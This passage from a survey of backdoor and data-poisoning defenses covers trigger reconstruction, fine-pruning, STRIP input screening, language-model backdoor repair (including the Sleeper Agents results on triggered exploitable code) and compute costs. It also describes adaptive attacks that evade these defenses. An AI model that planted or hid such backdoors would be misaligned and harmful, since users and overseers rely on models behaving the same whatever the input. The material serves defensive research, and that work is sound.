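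Suppose a network has ten labels and the search returns these masks:

| Label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 92 | 85 | 101 | 78 | 96 | 88 | 120 | 14 | 83 | 99 |
| Distance from the median | 2 | 5 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 30 | 76 | 7 | 9 |
| Anomaly index | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The median mask size is 90. The median of the ten distances from it, called the median absolute deviation, is 8. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 11.9, which is on the same scale as the standard deviation of a normal distribution. Each label's anomaly index is its distance divided by 11.9. The defender flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so label 7 is the suspected target. Label 6 also scores above 2, but its mask is unusually large, which does not indicate a backdoor.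 With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, label 7 would score only 2.7, because its tiny mask inflates the standard deviation used to calculate the score.

Wang and colleagues tried the test on six backdoored networks that recognized digits, traffic signs or faces. All six scored above 3, and all their clean counterparts scored below 2. In four of the six, the test flagged only the infected label. It also flagged 23 clean labels in a face network with 1,283 labels, and one clean label in another with 2,622.

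The search does not always find the attacker's patch. Four of the backdoors used a white square, and the search found a similar patch in the same place. The other two used triggers designed to excite particular neurons. For these, the search found a much smaller patch in a different part of the image, and it activated the backdoor just as well. In one case, the patch had a mask size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the attacker's trigger.

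A defender can repair the network by stamping the patch on clean images, keeping their correct labels, and fine-tuning on them. One epoch of this, in most cases on a tenth of the training data, reduced attack success rates from at least 97% to at most 6.7% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points. The same fine-tuning without the patch left all four white-square backdoors working more than 93% of the time.

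The test assumes a small trigger, few infected labels, and a backdoor that works on every input. On traffic signs, it stopped working once the trigger square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. It also failed when the attacker infected more than eight of the 43 labels, although the search still recovered the right patches. It failed because infecting many labels shifts the median. In the ten-label example, if five labels had masks between 14 and 20, the median would fall between the two groups, at around 54, and none of the five would score above 1. A backdoor that works only on images from certain classes also evades the basic search. Wang and colleagues caught one by searching every pair of source and target labels, which takes many more searches.

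Some attacks don't use a fixed patch. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that searches for such a patch miss triggers like a change in an image's style. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, add to this list triggers that a generator designs separately for each image. A targeted attack has no trigger, so Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) conclude that detectors based on reconstructing a trigger can't catch it.

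### Repairing a model without knowing the trigger

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) proposed a repair that doesn't require searching for the trigger. It relies on an earlier observation that triggered images activate neurons that are nearly inactive on clean ones. The backdoor uses this spare capacity in the network.

The defender runs clean images through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer (convolutional layers pick out visual patterns). They delete neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and check the accuracy after each deletion. They stop when accuracy has dropped by a set amount, such as 4%. Then they fine-tune the remaining network on clean images, which restores most of the lost accuracy.

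Neither step is reliable by itself. Fine-tuning alone fails because it changes only neurons that the training images activate, and clean images don't activate the backdoor's neurons. Pruning alone works on an ordinary backdoor, but Liu and colleagues designed an adaptive attack that defeats it. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its idle neurons, and trains the backdoor into the remaining ones. The attacker then puts the idle neurons back as decoys, adjusted so that they stay idle. A defender who prunes the least active neurons removes the decoys first. On face recognition, this backdoor kept working until pruning had reduced clean accuracy below 23%. But because the backdoor shares its neurons with the ordinary task, fine-tuning on clean images changes them, so combining the two steps works against both attacks.

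| System | Attack | Attack success rate, no defense | After fine-tuning only | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Face recognition | Adaptive | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | Ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech recognition | Adaptive | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Adaptive | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

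Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points and raised it on traffic signs. The traffic-sign backdoor was the hardest to remove, partly because the attack succeeded if the model gave any wrong answer.

All three systems were convolutional networks with the same type of neuron, and Liu and colleagues don't guarantee that their results extend to other networks. Fine-tuning starts from parameters that the attacker chose, and the attacker might choose ones from which training on clean data never removes the backdoor. Adding noise to the parameters first would make this harder for the attacker, but with enough noise the defender is in effect training from scratch. The loss of accuracy may also vary between networks. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy dropped quickly when they applied fine-pruning to their own traffic-sign network.

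A defender can run fine-pruning on any downloaded model without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. Afterward, they can easily check clean accuracy, but they can't tell whether the repair worked, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger.

### Screening inputs while the model is in use

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) leaves the model unchanged and looks for triggers in the inputs. It blends each input with other images and checks whether the model's prediction stays confident. Blending a clean photo of a dog with a photo of a ship makes the prediction uncertain. But if the dog wears the yellow sticker that triggers the backdoor, the model still classifies the blend as a parrot with high confidence, whatever the other photo shows.

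For each incoming image, the defender makes $N$ copies, blends each with a different clean image, and feeds the blends to the model. Let $y_{n,i}$ be the probability that the model gives to class $i$ for blend $n$. The image's score is the average entropy

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i},$$

where $M$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, a blend contributes 0 if the model is certain of its answer and 3.32 if it considers all ten equally likely. A low score suggests a trigger. Gao and colleagues describe the method as checking whether predictions vary from blend to blend, but the formula measures how unsure the model is about each one. The two usually go together, because blending clean photos tends to produce both.

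The defender sets the threshold using clean images only. On CIFAR-10, clean images scored 0.97 on average with a standard deviation of 0.30, and a threshold of 0.28 wrongly rejected about 1% of them. With a small trigger, the highest score among 2,000 triggered images was below 0.00000001, so the filter missed none. It also missed none on traffic signs. On handwritten digits, it missed 1.85% of the images with one of the two triggers at the same false alarm rate, although the paper's text gives a miss rate below 1%.

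STRIP handles some cases that defeat Neural Cleanse. It caught every image whose trigger, a cartoon cat at 70% transparency, covered the whole picture, and it worked almost perfectly on a network with ten backdoors, one for each label. It needs only the model's outputs, but screening an image requires an extra prediction for each blend. Gao and colleagues used 100 blends in most tests and found ten sufficient for traffic signs.

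A backdoor that works only on certain classes is a problem here as well. Gao and colleagues built one that worked 98% of the time on images from seven source classes but rarely on two others. A blended image may no longer look like a source class, so the trigger stops working and the model's prediction becomes uncertain, as it would for a clean image. The scores of clean and triggered images then overlap, and a threshold set from clean images no longer separates them.

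An attacker who expects STRIP can also train the model to evade it. In one adaptive attack, the attacker blended triggered images with clean ones, gave the blends random labels, and added them to the training set. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time, and triggered images scored about the same as clean ones. Gao and colleagues noticed that clean images scored above 3.0, close to the maximum, which a defender would see when setting the threshold. The defender would then know not to trust the model, but still couldn't use STRIP to screen its inputs.

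*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) extends STRIP to text and audio. For text, the defender can replace random words instead of blending images, since the replacements will usually leave the trigger in place.

### Repair and trigger recovery in language models

Neural Cleanse tests each label in a list, but a model that writes free text has no such list. The attacker's target might be a particular sentence, a malicious link, or a general willingness to answer harmful requests. The trigger might be a word, a writing style or a sentence structure, so there is no natural equivalent of the smallest patch either. Researchers have therefore looked for something other than the trigger. BAIT (2025), a scanner by Shen and colleagues, tries to reconstruct the attacker's target output. BEEAR (2024), a repair method by Zeng and colleagues,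 looks for the trigger's effect inside the model. It searches for a change to one internal layer that makes the model begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure", then trains the model to refuse despite that change.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) compared BEEAR with four other repairs and a new one of their own in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 20,000 ordinary examples and 200 poisoned ones, which taught it to obey harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. After applying each repair, they sent the model 99 harmful requests with the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of these requests that the model did not refuse. To check that the model was still useful, they had GPT-4o grade its answers to ordinary questions on a scale of 0 to 10.

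| Repair | Random string as trigger | Shakespearean style as trigger | Sentence structure as trigger | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% | 5.3–5.4 |
| Pruning | 75% | 92% | 71% | 5.0–5.5 |
| Rounding parameters to 4 bits | 83% | 88% | 69% | 4.8–5.1 |
| CROW (keeps neighboring layers consistent) | 76% | 91% | 77% | 4.9–5.3 |
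| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% | 5.2–5.4 |

Most of the older repairs barely weakened the backdoors. BEEAR did much better, but its best result came from the model that had lost most of its usefulness, with a usefulness score of 1.6.

Iwahana and colleagues' own repair starts by adding a second, dummy backdoor. The defender picks a trigger, "BadMagic", and fine-tunes the model to answer harmful requests that contain it, then fine-tunes the model to refuse those same requests. This also removes most of the attacker's backdoor, even though the defender never learns its trigger. The fine-tuning row in the table serves as a control. That method also trains the model to refuse harmful requests, but without a dummy trigger, and it left far more of each backdoor in place.

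This is probably because both backdoors use the same internal mechanism to switch the model from refusing to complying. Iwahana and colleagues measured how each trigger shifted the model's activations and compared the shifts' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions match. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and mostly 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as a random string and a writing style.

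The repair also worked on two other small models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, where no backdoor succeeded more than about 3% of the time afterward. Mistral's usefulness score fell from about 4.6 to 4.1. The main limitation is that the defender must know what the attacker wanted. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one made it obey harmful requests, removing the dummy did little against the unknown one. A defender could plant several dummies for several possible goals, but this would take more work and perhaps damage the model more. Iwahana and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, such as a backdoor trained so that its activation shifts point in an unusual direction.

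These results improve on those in the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write exploitable code in response to a trigger and found that the backdoor persisted through safety training. In the 2026 comparison, a backdoor also survived ordinary fine-tuning, with the Shakespeare trigger still working 88% of the time. But the comparison shows that a more specific repair can succeed, at least when the defender guesses the attacker's goal and the attacker hasn't prepared for the repair.

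### Machine unlearning as a remedy

A defender who has the training data may discover the poisoned examples only after the model is trained. Retraining without them is expensive, so machine unlearning methods try to remove their influence from the trained model instead. Researchers developed many of these methods to handle people's requests that companies delete their data. Unlearning starts from a list of the examples to remove, whereas Neural Cleanse's repair starts from a reconstructed trigger.

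Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that existing unlearning methods do not remove the effects of poisoned data. They saw some signs that unlearning could do so efficiently, but concluded that it currently offers little benefit over retraining. They also warned that narrow evaluations can create false confidence in methods that have no provable guarantee. *MUBox* (2025), a framework for evaluating unlearning, made the task easier by assuming that the defender had already identified the poisoned data, but results still varied a lot with the type of attack and its settings. For instance, one method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy when the number of images with flipped labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

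Unlearning for privacy aims to produce the model that retraining without the listed examples would have produced. A defender will probably find and list only some of the poison, and retraining on the rest would put the backdoor back. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) therefore treat poison as a separate problem, in which the method must remove the trigger's whole effect after seeing only part of the poisoned data. Unlearning with their method lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on. Like the dummy backdoor, their method has to generalize from known poison to unknown poison, but it starts with real examples of the attack.

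### What acting late gains and loses

Defenses that act on a trained model don't need the training data, so they depend less on how the backdoor got in. Abbasi and colleagues describe attackers who edit the parameters of a published model, which leaves no poisoned data for a filter to find. In the *Neural Cleanse* experiments, an attacker without the original training data had backdoored two of the six networks, and the test detected both.

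The disadvantage is that the attack has already succeeded. The defender usually can't access the poisoned examples and has to guess what the backdoor looks like: a small patch, a set of idle neurons, a trigger that overrides any image, or a known goal. An attacker who controlled the training can build a backdoor that doesn't fit the guess, as the adaptive attacks on pruning and STRIP showed. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, such an attacker can provably plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's outputs will find. None of these trigger-based methods addresses indiscriminate attacks.

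A correct alarm can also be hard to act on. Wang and colleagues note that repair is the only option for a user who depends on a particular pretrained model or has no data to train a replacement. Screening can help with repair, because every triggered input it catches gives the defender a copy of the trigger. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their six networks with the attackers' real triggers instead of the reconstructed ones, no attack succeeded more than 1.5% of the time. But the defender gets that copy only after the attacker has started using the backdoor, and only if the filter catches a triggered input.

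## The cost of a defense in training runs and repeated passes

Filtering data, searching a model for a trigger and screening inputs take different amounts of computation at different times. One ordinary training run is a convenient unit for comparing these amounts. To learn from an image, a network computes its answer (a forward pass) and then works back through its layers to find how each parameter should change (a backward pass). Together, these make one training pass. A run of 100 epochs over 50,000 images takes 5 million training passes. A forward pass alone takes about a third of the computation of a training pass, because the backward pass takes roughly twice as much as the forward one.

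Each round of filtering and retraining adds about one training run, while a search for a trigger takes thousands of small optimization steps. A defense can also slow training without adding a run. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) puts the slowdown from clipping gradients and adding noise at about a factor of ten, equivalent to nine extra runs.

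These costs recur whenever the data or the model changes. If a developer retrains every week and the filter needs its own training run, that adds 52 runs a year. A filter that checks each example separately only has to process new examples. The developer has to repeat a trigger search for each new model, even if only a few training examples changed.

The computation needed for screening grows with use instead. STRIP, a filter that blends each input with other images, needs up to 100 extra predictions per input. At that rate, screening 150,000 inputs takes as much computation as the whole 100-epoch training run, and a service with a million inputs a day reaches that number in under four hours. Other screening methods vary widely in speed. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) reports 11 to 27 milliseconds per image for its own defense, FIRE, and 1.4 to 1.6 seconds for a competitor called ZIP, both on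 an Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU. At a million images a day, ZIP would need about 17 of those GPUs running continuously, and FIRE less than one. For language models, *ConfGuard* (2025) reports an average of 5.42 seconds per query without a defense, 7.33 seconds with a filter that checks how predictable the text is, and 10.94 seconds with another filter called ONION.

### Testing an example by training with and without it

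The most direct way to test whether an example is harmful is to train with and without it. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed this as a defense for the spam filter SpamBayes and called it reject on negative impact. For each new message, the defender draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages from existing mail, trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the new message, and compares their errors on the 50. The defender repeats this five times and rejects the message if it causes too many errors on average.

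The test worked perfectly against attack emails stuffed with dictionary words. Each of these reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so one threshold separated the two groups. The test failed against attacks aimed at one particular future email, because the validation messages didn't include that email and showed no damage.

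SpamBayes learns by counting words, so training it on 21 messages takes almost no time. A neural network trained on 20 photos would be so inaccurate that the effect of adding one more would be indistinguishable from random variation. The defender would need realistically sized training sets, and each test would take about as much computation as a full training run. Testing 50,000 images by leaving out each one in turn takes 50,000 runs.

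*RPP* (2026), which proposes a detector of poisoned examples, reports that one training run on CIFAR-10 takes 9.64 minutes on an A100. At that speed, 50,000 runs take 335 days. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin used a faster training procedure that takes 15 seconds per model on an A100, so the same 50,000 runs would take less than nine days.

Even with unlimited time, the method works poorly against backdoors. If an attacker planted 500 stickered photos, removing one leaves 499, and the backdoor works as well as before. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) calls the method sample-inefficient and says its results depend on how the defender picks the subsets. *Technical Report* (2018), a study of poisoning and evasion attacks, found that the defender also needs several passes over the data. The first pass should reject only the most harmful examples, and later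 passes should use lower thresholds, because the remaining poisons do less measurable damage as the data gets cleaner. Even with repeated passes, most low-impact poisons got through.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of leaving out an example without retraining. They ask what would happen if the example counted very slightly more during training. Let $z_i$ be a training example, $z_v$ a validation example, $\ell$ the loss and $\theta$ the trained parameters. The estimated effect on the loss at $z_v$ is

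$$\mathcal{I}(z_i, z_v) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(z_v)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i).$$

The gradient on the right gives the direction in which $z_i$ pushes the parameters. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse converts that push into a change in the parameters. The gradient on the left shows whether that change improves or worsens the model on $z_v$. A positive result means that $z_i$ worsens it.

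The Hessian, $H$, takes the most computation. For a network with 11 million parameters, it has 121 trillion entries, so nobody computes it in full. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses an approximation called EK-FAC, which replaces the Hessian with much smaller matrices for each layer, to score training data for language models with billions of parameters. After that, each training example needs only one training pass.

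The defender still has to train a model on the suspect data first. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a defense for text summarization models, fine-tunes the model on the possibly poisoned data, scores every example's influence in one training pass, and sends the highest-scoring 20% to a second filter. With 100 epochs of fine-tuning, the scoring pass adds just 1% to the compute.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small language models on controlled splits of the data to check influence estimates from three approximations of the Hessian. On average, the high-influence examples were relevant to the output in question, but they did not always have the property being tested, and the results varied by setting. *f-INE* (2025) tested influence estimates on poisoned instructions that made a model speak negatively about Joe Biden. The top 20% of examples by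 influence contained just over 60% of the poisons with the paper's own method and 44% with an older method, LESS. A random ranking would have found 20%. These scores measured influence on answers about Biden, so the defender had to know the attacker's topic already. Like reject on negative impact, influence functions can only detect damage to the outputs that the defender chooses to check.

### Sever

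Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, need no validation examples. They look for training examples that jointly pull the model in one direction.

1. Fit a model to the data in the ordinary way.
2. Compute the gradient $\nabla f_i(w)$ of each example's loss at the fitted parameters $w$.
3. Subtract the average gradient $\hat{\nabla}$ from each and find the direction $v$ along which the results vary most.
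4. Score each example by $\tau_i = \left((\nabla f_i(w) - \hat{\nabla})\cdot v\right)^2$.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and start again from step 1.

The score has the same form as in spectral signatures, with gradients in place of features. A small regression shows why it works. Suppose a model predicts $y = wx$, nine clean points lie at $x = 1$, $y = 1$, and the attacker adds one at $x = 3$, $y = -3$. The least-squares fit is $w = 0$, so the model predicts zero for every input. An example's gradient is $x(wx - y)$, which is $-1$ for each clean point and $9$ for the planted one. The gradients sum to zero because the fit is optimal, but the planted point scores $9^2 = 81$ and each clean point scores 1. Removing the planted point and refitting gives $w = 1$.

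In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues removed a fixed share of the data in each of $r$ rounds. For regression they used four rounds and removed half the assumed share of outliers in each, so they removed twice that share in total. For spam classification they used two rounds. On 4,137 emails with 1% poison added, the worst attack raised the error from 3% on clean data to 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for simpler outlier filters.

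With 3% poison, two rounds were not always enough. The error stayed at or below 7% in 42 of 48 attacks but reached 13.5% in one of the other six. In those six, the first model classified some of the poisoned emails correctly, so their gradients were zero and they looked harmless. After the filter removed the more obvious poisoned emails, the next model misclassified some of the remaining ones, which raised their scores. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% in all six attacks.

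Sever is proven to limit the damage to an amount that depends on the share of outliers and not on the number of parameters, provided that the clean gradients don't vary too much. The proof covers a version that repeatedly removes a random number of high-scoring examples until it finds none to remove. The experiments use a version with a fixed number of rounds, which has no such guarantee but needs a more predictable amount of compute. It adds $r$ training runs, plus one singular vector computation per round. That computation is quick for a linear spam filter. For a network with 11 million parameters, storing the gradients of 50,000 images would take about 2 terabytes, so a defender would probably use only the last layer's gradients.

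### Why trigger search depends on the number of labels

Neural Cleanse needs one search per label because the defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose. Catching backdoors that work only on images from one class requires a search for every pair of source and target labels, which means 90 searches for 10 labels and 999,000 for 1,000. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that removing the backdoor afterward takes almost no computation by comparison.

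Most of this work goes into labels that have no backdoor. A scan could run a few steps for every label and continue only with those that have the smallest triggers so far, but this can drop the true target, whose trigger often shrinks slowly at first. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* that after two rounds the target label had the smallest trigger in only 60% to 70% of backdoored models.

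Their solution borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payoffs. Each label, or pair of labels, is one machine, or "arm". The scanner first gives every arm two rounds of optimization. From then on, it picks one arm at a time. With probability 0.3 it picks at random, and otherwise it picks the label $l$ with the highest value of

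$$A(l) = \frac{\lVert M_1(l)\rVert_1 - \lVert M(l)\rVert_1}{t(l)} + \frac{\beta}{\lVert M(l)\rVert_1},$$

where $M_1(l)$ is the mask of the first working trigger for the label, $M(l)$ the current mask, $t(l)$ the time spent on the label so far, and $\beta$ is 100,000. (The published formula has the first difference the other way round, which would penalize fast progress, but the explanation around it makes the intention clear.) Suppose one label's mask has shrunk from 2,000 to 500 in ten seconds, and another's from 1,800 to 1,500. The first label scores $150 + 200 = 350$ and the second about $30 + 67 = 97$, so the first usually gets the next round. The random picks give a slow starter another chance.

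With 1,000 labels, even two rounds per label take a lot of computation. Shen and colleagues therefore add a pre-screening step that needs only forward passes. A backdoored model tends to give the target label a fairly high score even on clean images, because it was trained on images from many classes with that label. The scanner keeps a label only if its score ranks in the top quarter for at least 65% of the clean images. On the ImageNet dataset, this cut the number of labels from 1,000 to 20.

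They tested the scanners on seven backdoored and seven clean ImageNet models, using one Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000:

| Scanner | Average time per model | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, all labels | 221,000 seconds (61 hours) | 71% |
| Neural Cleanse, continuing with the 100 most promising labels | 43,000 seconds | 64% |
| ABS, which looks for suspicious neurons | 4,900 seconds | 100% |
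| K-Arm | 19,000 seconds | 88% |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | 224 seconds | 100% |

For backdoors that work on only one class, Neural Cleanse needed about two weeks per model. The best version of K-Arm took 4,000 seconds and classified all 13 models correctly.

### The costs for 50,000 images

These methods can be compared on one scale by assuming 50,000 images, 100 epochs and 128 images per step, which gives about 39,100 steps per run. The trigger search is assumed to take 300 steps per label, as in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), also with 128 images per step. The last column uses the 9.64 minutes per run from *RPP*.

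| Defense | Repeated work | Extra training runs | Time on one A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without each image in turn | 50,000 runs | 50,000 | 335 days |
| Sever with $r$ rounds | $r$ runs and $r$ scoring passes over the data | about $1.01r$ | 19 minutes for $r=2$, 39 for $r=4$ |
| Filtering once and retraining | One run and one forward pass over the data | about 1 | 10 minutes |
| Trigger search, 10 labels | 3,000 steps | 0.08 | 44 seconds |
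| Trigger search, all pairs of 10 labels | 27,000 steps | 0.7 | 7 minutes |
| Trigger search, 1,000 labels | 300,000 steps | 7.7 | 74 minutes |
| Trigger search, all pairs of 1,000 labels | 300 million steps | 7,700 | 51 days |
| Fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images for 10 epochs | 25,000 training passes | 0.005 | 3 seconds |

The rows with 1,000 labels underestimate the running time because they change the number of labels but keep the same images and network. In Shen and colleagues' test on ImageNet, Neural Cleanse took 221 seconds per label because the images and networks were larger and the search ran for longer.

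Searching the model for a trigger takes less than a tenth of the compute of filtering and retraining when there are 10 labels, but almost eight times as much when there are 1,000. A developer with many labels therefore has a reason to filter the data, if it is available, or to use a scheduler like K-Arm.

### The costs for a language-model fine-tuning set

A defense's extra passes are larger relative to a fine-tuning run because the run is so short. The Alpaca dataset, a widely used set of instructions and answers, has 52,002 examples according to *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025). With three epochs, a run takes 156,006 training passes, so scoring each example once takes a third as many passes as the run itself.

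| Defense | Repeated work | Extra fine-tuning runs |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without each example in turn | 52,002 runs | 52,002 |
| Sever with $r$ rounds | $r$ runs and $r$ scoring passes | about $1.33r$ |
| Influence scores, then filtering and retraining | One run and one scoring pass, plus the approximate Hessian | at least 1.33 |
| Gradient filter on the model before fine-tuning | One scoring pass | 0.33 |
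| Repair by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples for three epochs | 3,000 training passes | 0.02 |
| Model judge | 52,002 calls | 0 |

The table has no row for trigger search because the model has no fixed list of labels. If the attacker's target is a sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about $10^{51}$ candidates. The scanner BAIT tries only first tokens, which reduces the search to at most 128,000 starting points. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model that has learned a fixed target sequence tends to produce the rest of it once the first token is in place. BAIT doesn't work on a backdoor that makes the model answer harmful requests, since the answer is different each time.

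A judge that reads each example once needs no training runs, but if it has ten times as many parameters as the model, reading all 52,002 Alpaca examples takes about as much computation as the fine-tuning run. The bill is still small. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) paid about $288 for 211,386 judgments, or 0.14 cents each. At that rate, judging the Alpaca set would cost $71. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) paid $577 for 153,000 calls, or 0.38 cents each, which would come to $196 for the same set. The cheaper calls were almost five times as long, so the difference comes from the choice of models. Neither project was looking for poison. At the price the first project paid for its largest model, judging the whole Alpaca set would cost about $11, assuming 700 tokens per example, including the judge's instructions.

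One call per example may not be enough. In *DKL* (2026), a model judge that filtered question-and-answer pairs for quality removed about 71% of the pairs that people had marked as ill-formed. Using three judges triples the number of calls to 156,006 but helps only if the judges make different mistakes.

### Measured running times

Published running times are hard to compare, partly because they depend on the hardware. *RPP* reports its detection time per image on two GPUs. An RTX 4090, a high-end consumer card, took 1.7 times as long as an A100 on CIFAR-10 but 3.5 times as long on handwritten digits, so no single factor converts one card's times into the other's.

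Papers also differ in which steps they count in the reported cost. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that its defense took 2,775 seconds on CIFAR-10, against 3,060 for ordinary training on the same machine. That is about 0.9 extra runs, excluding the first training run on the poisoned data and the retraining after the filter. Including one more run brings the total to about 1.9. The cost also grows with the square of the number of classes, so the search alone might take 77 hours on a dataset with 100 classes.

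A defense's running time can depend more on the amount of data than on the method. *GARD* (2026), a defense for models that match images with captions, took 42.5 minutes on an RTX 4090, compared with 215 minutes for the competing defense CleanCLIP. Both trained for ten epochs, but CleanCLIP used 500,000 examples and *GARD* used 20,000. *GARD* was about five times slower per example, but finished sooner because it needs less clean data, which is also useful in itself.

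Reported times vary especially widely for Neural Cleanse. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports 2.3 seconds per sample on handwritten digits, 75 on traffic signs and 250 on faces. Traffic signs take 32 times as long as digits but have only about four times as many labels (43 versus 10), so the images and networks must account for much of the increase. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports six hours for Neural Cleanse on a model that matches images with text.

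For language models, *CSO-LLM* (2026) compared seven scanning methods on a small model with 600 million parameters that sorts film reviews into two classes. The scans took between 8 and 1,400 minutes on one A100. Searching through actual words is slow but recovers the trigger, and the time it takes grows with the number of classes and roughly with the square of the longest trigger length. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) stopped every scan after six hours, so its times reflect that limit rather than the length of a complete search.

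Abad and colleagues ran 15 defenses on the same hardware, which is the best way to compare their running times. The 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days of computation, or about 87 minutes each. Three defenses failed to finish some experiments within ten hours. The running time of several others depended on whether the model had a backdoor. Some took longer on clean models, perhaps because the search continues when there is nothing to find. A developer who times a defense only on backdoored models may therefore underestimate its usual running time.

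### Whether more computation buys more protection

Repeating a defense sometimes catches more poisons. Sever's third round found poisons that the first two had missed, because each new model made it possible to detect examples that were hidden under the previous one.

On ImageNet, by contrast, K-Arm with pre-screening was almost 1,000 times faster than Neural Cleanse and also more accurate. According to Shen and colleagues, Neural Cleanse does worse partly because it runs so many search steps on clean labels. Given enough steps, it finds small natural features that act like triggers, such as a dog's nose that makes a model classify a cat as a dog, and raises a false alarm. The test had only 14 models, but the pattern was similar in more than 3,000 models from TrojAI, a US government competition for detecting backdoors. K-Arm with pre-screening also assumes that the target label scores high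 on clean images, and Shen and colleagues describe an adaptive attack that trains the model to keep that score low.

The three defenses that ran out of time in some of Abad and colleagues' experiments had mixed results in the ones they finished. PDB was among the best defenses on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-100, where it left attack success rates of 21% to 37% and kept clean accuracy above 60%. The other two did badly on CIFAR-100, where Compatibility Clustering left attack success rates of 56% to 95% and AIBD reduced clean accuracy to about 3%.

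Extra training steps are also wasted if the model already classifies the clean data correctly. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on a clean 5% of the training data. In one attack with a poison rate of 5%, the model already classified 99% of those clean images correctly, so fine-tuning hardly changed it and the backdoor survived. At a poison rate of 10%, the model classified 92% of them correctly, and fine-tuning weakened the backdoor much more. More epochs on the same images would probably not have helped at the 5% poison rate.

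Computation can make a proof possible, however. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin add random noise to every training image, remove it with a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise), and train on the result. This also removes much of the faint noise that a clean-label attacker has added. Used once, the method needs no extra training runs, only a pass of each image through a diffusion model that somebody else has already trained. It reduced the success rate of a strong targeted attack from 65% to 9%, with clean accuracy of 86.5%. A voting defense with 250 models reduced it to 10%, with clean accuracy of 70.2%. A clean-label backdoor succeeded slightly less often against the 250 models (12%) than against the diffusion method (17%), but the 250 models again had much lower accuracy.

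Voting can take less computation than you would expect from the number of models. If each of the 250 models trains on its own 1/250 of the data for the usual number of epochs, their training passes add up to one ordinary run. For the denoising defense, by contrast, Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models, each on a full dataset with different random noise, to certify how much an attacker could alter the training images without changing a prediction. That took 1.7 days on an A100 at 15 seconds per model, and would have taken 67 days at *RPP*'s speed. The additional 9,999 runs were for the certificate and did not make any single model harder to poison.

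## Which attacks a defense covers

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin trained their 10,000 models to prove how much tampering the denoising defense withstands. Few defenses come with such a proof, so a developer usually has to judge which attacks a defense stops by looking at what its designers assumed and tested.

Neural Cleanse assumes that a backdoor's trigger is small, and in tests it detected six backdoors that fit this assumption. Those tests give no reason to expect it to detect backdoors with other kinds of trigger.

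A guarantee applies to every attack within a stated limit, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, but the limit can be very narrow. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin's guarantee covers changes to existing training images whose total size, summed over the dataset, stays below
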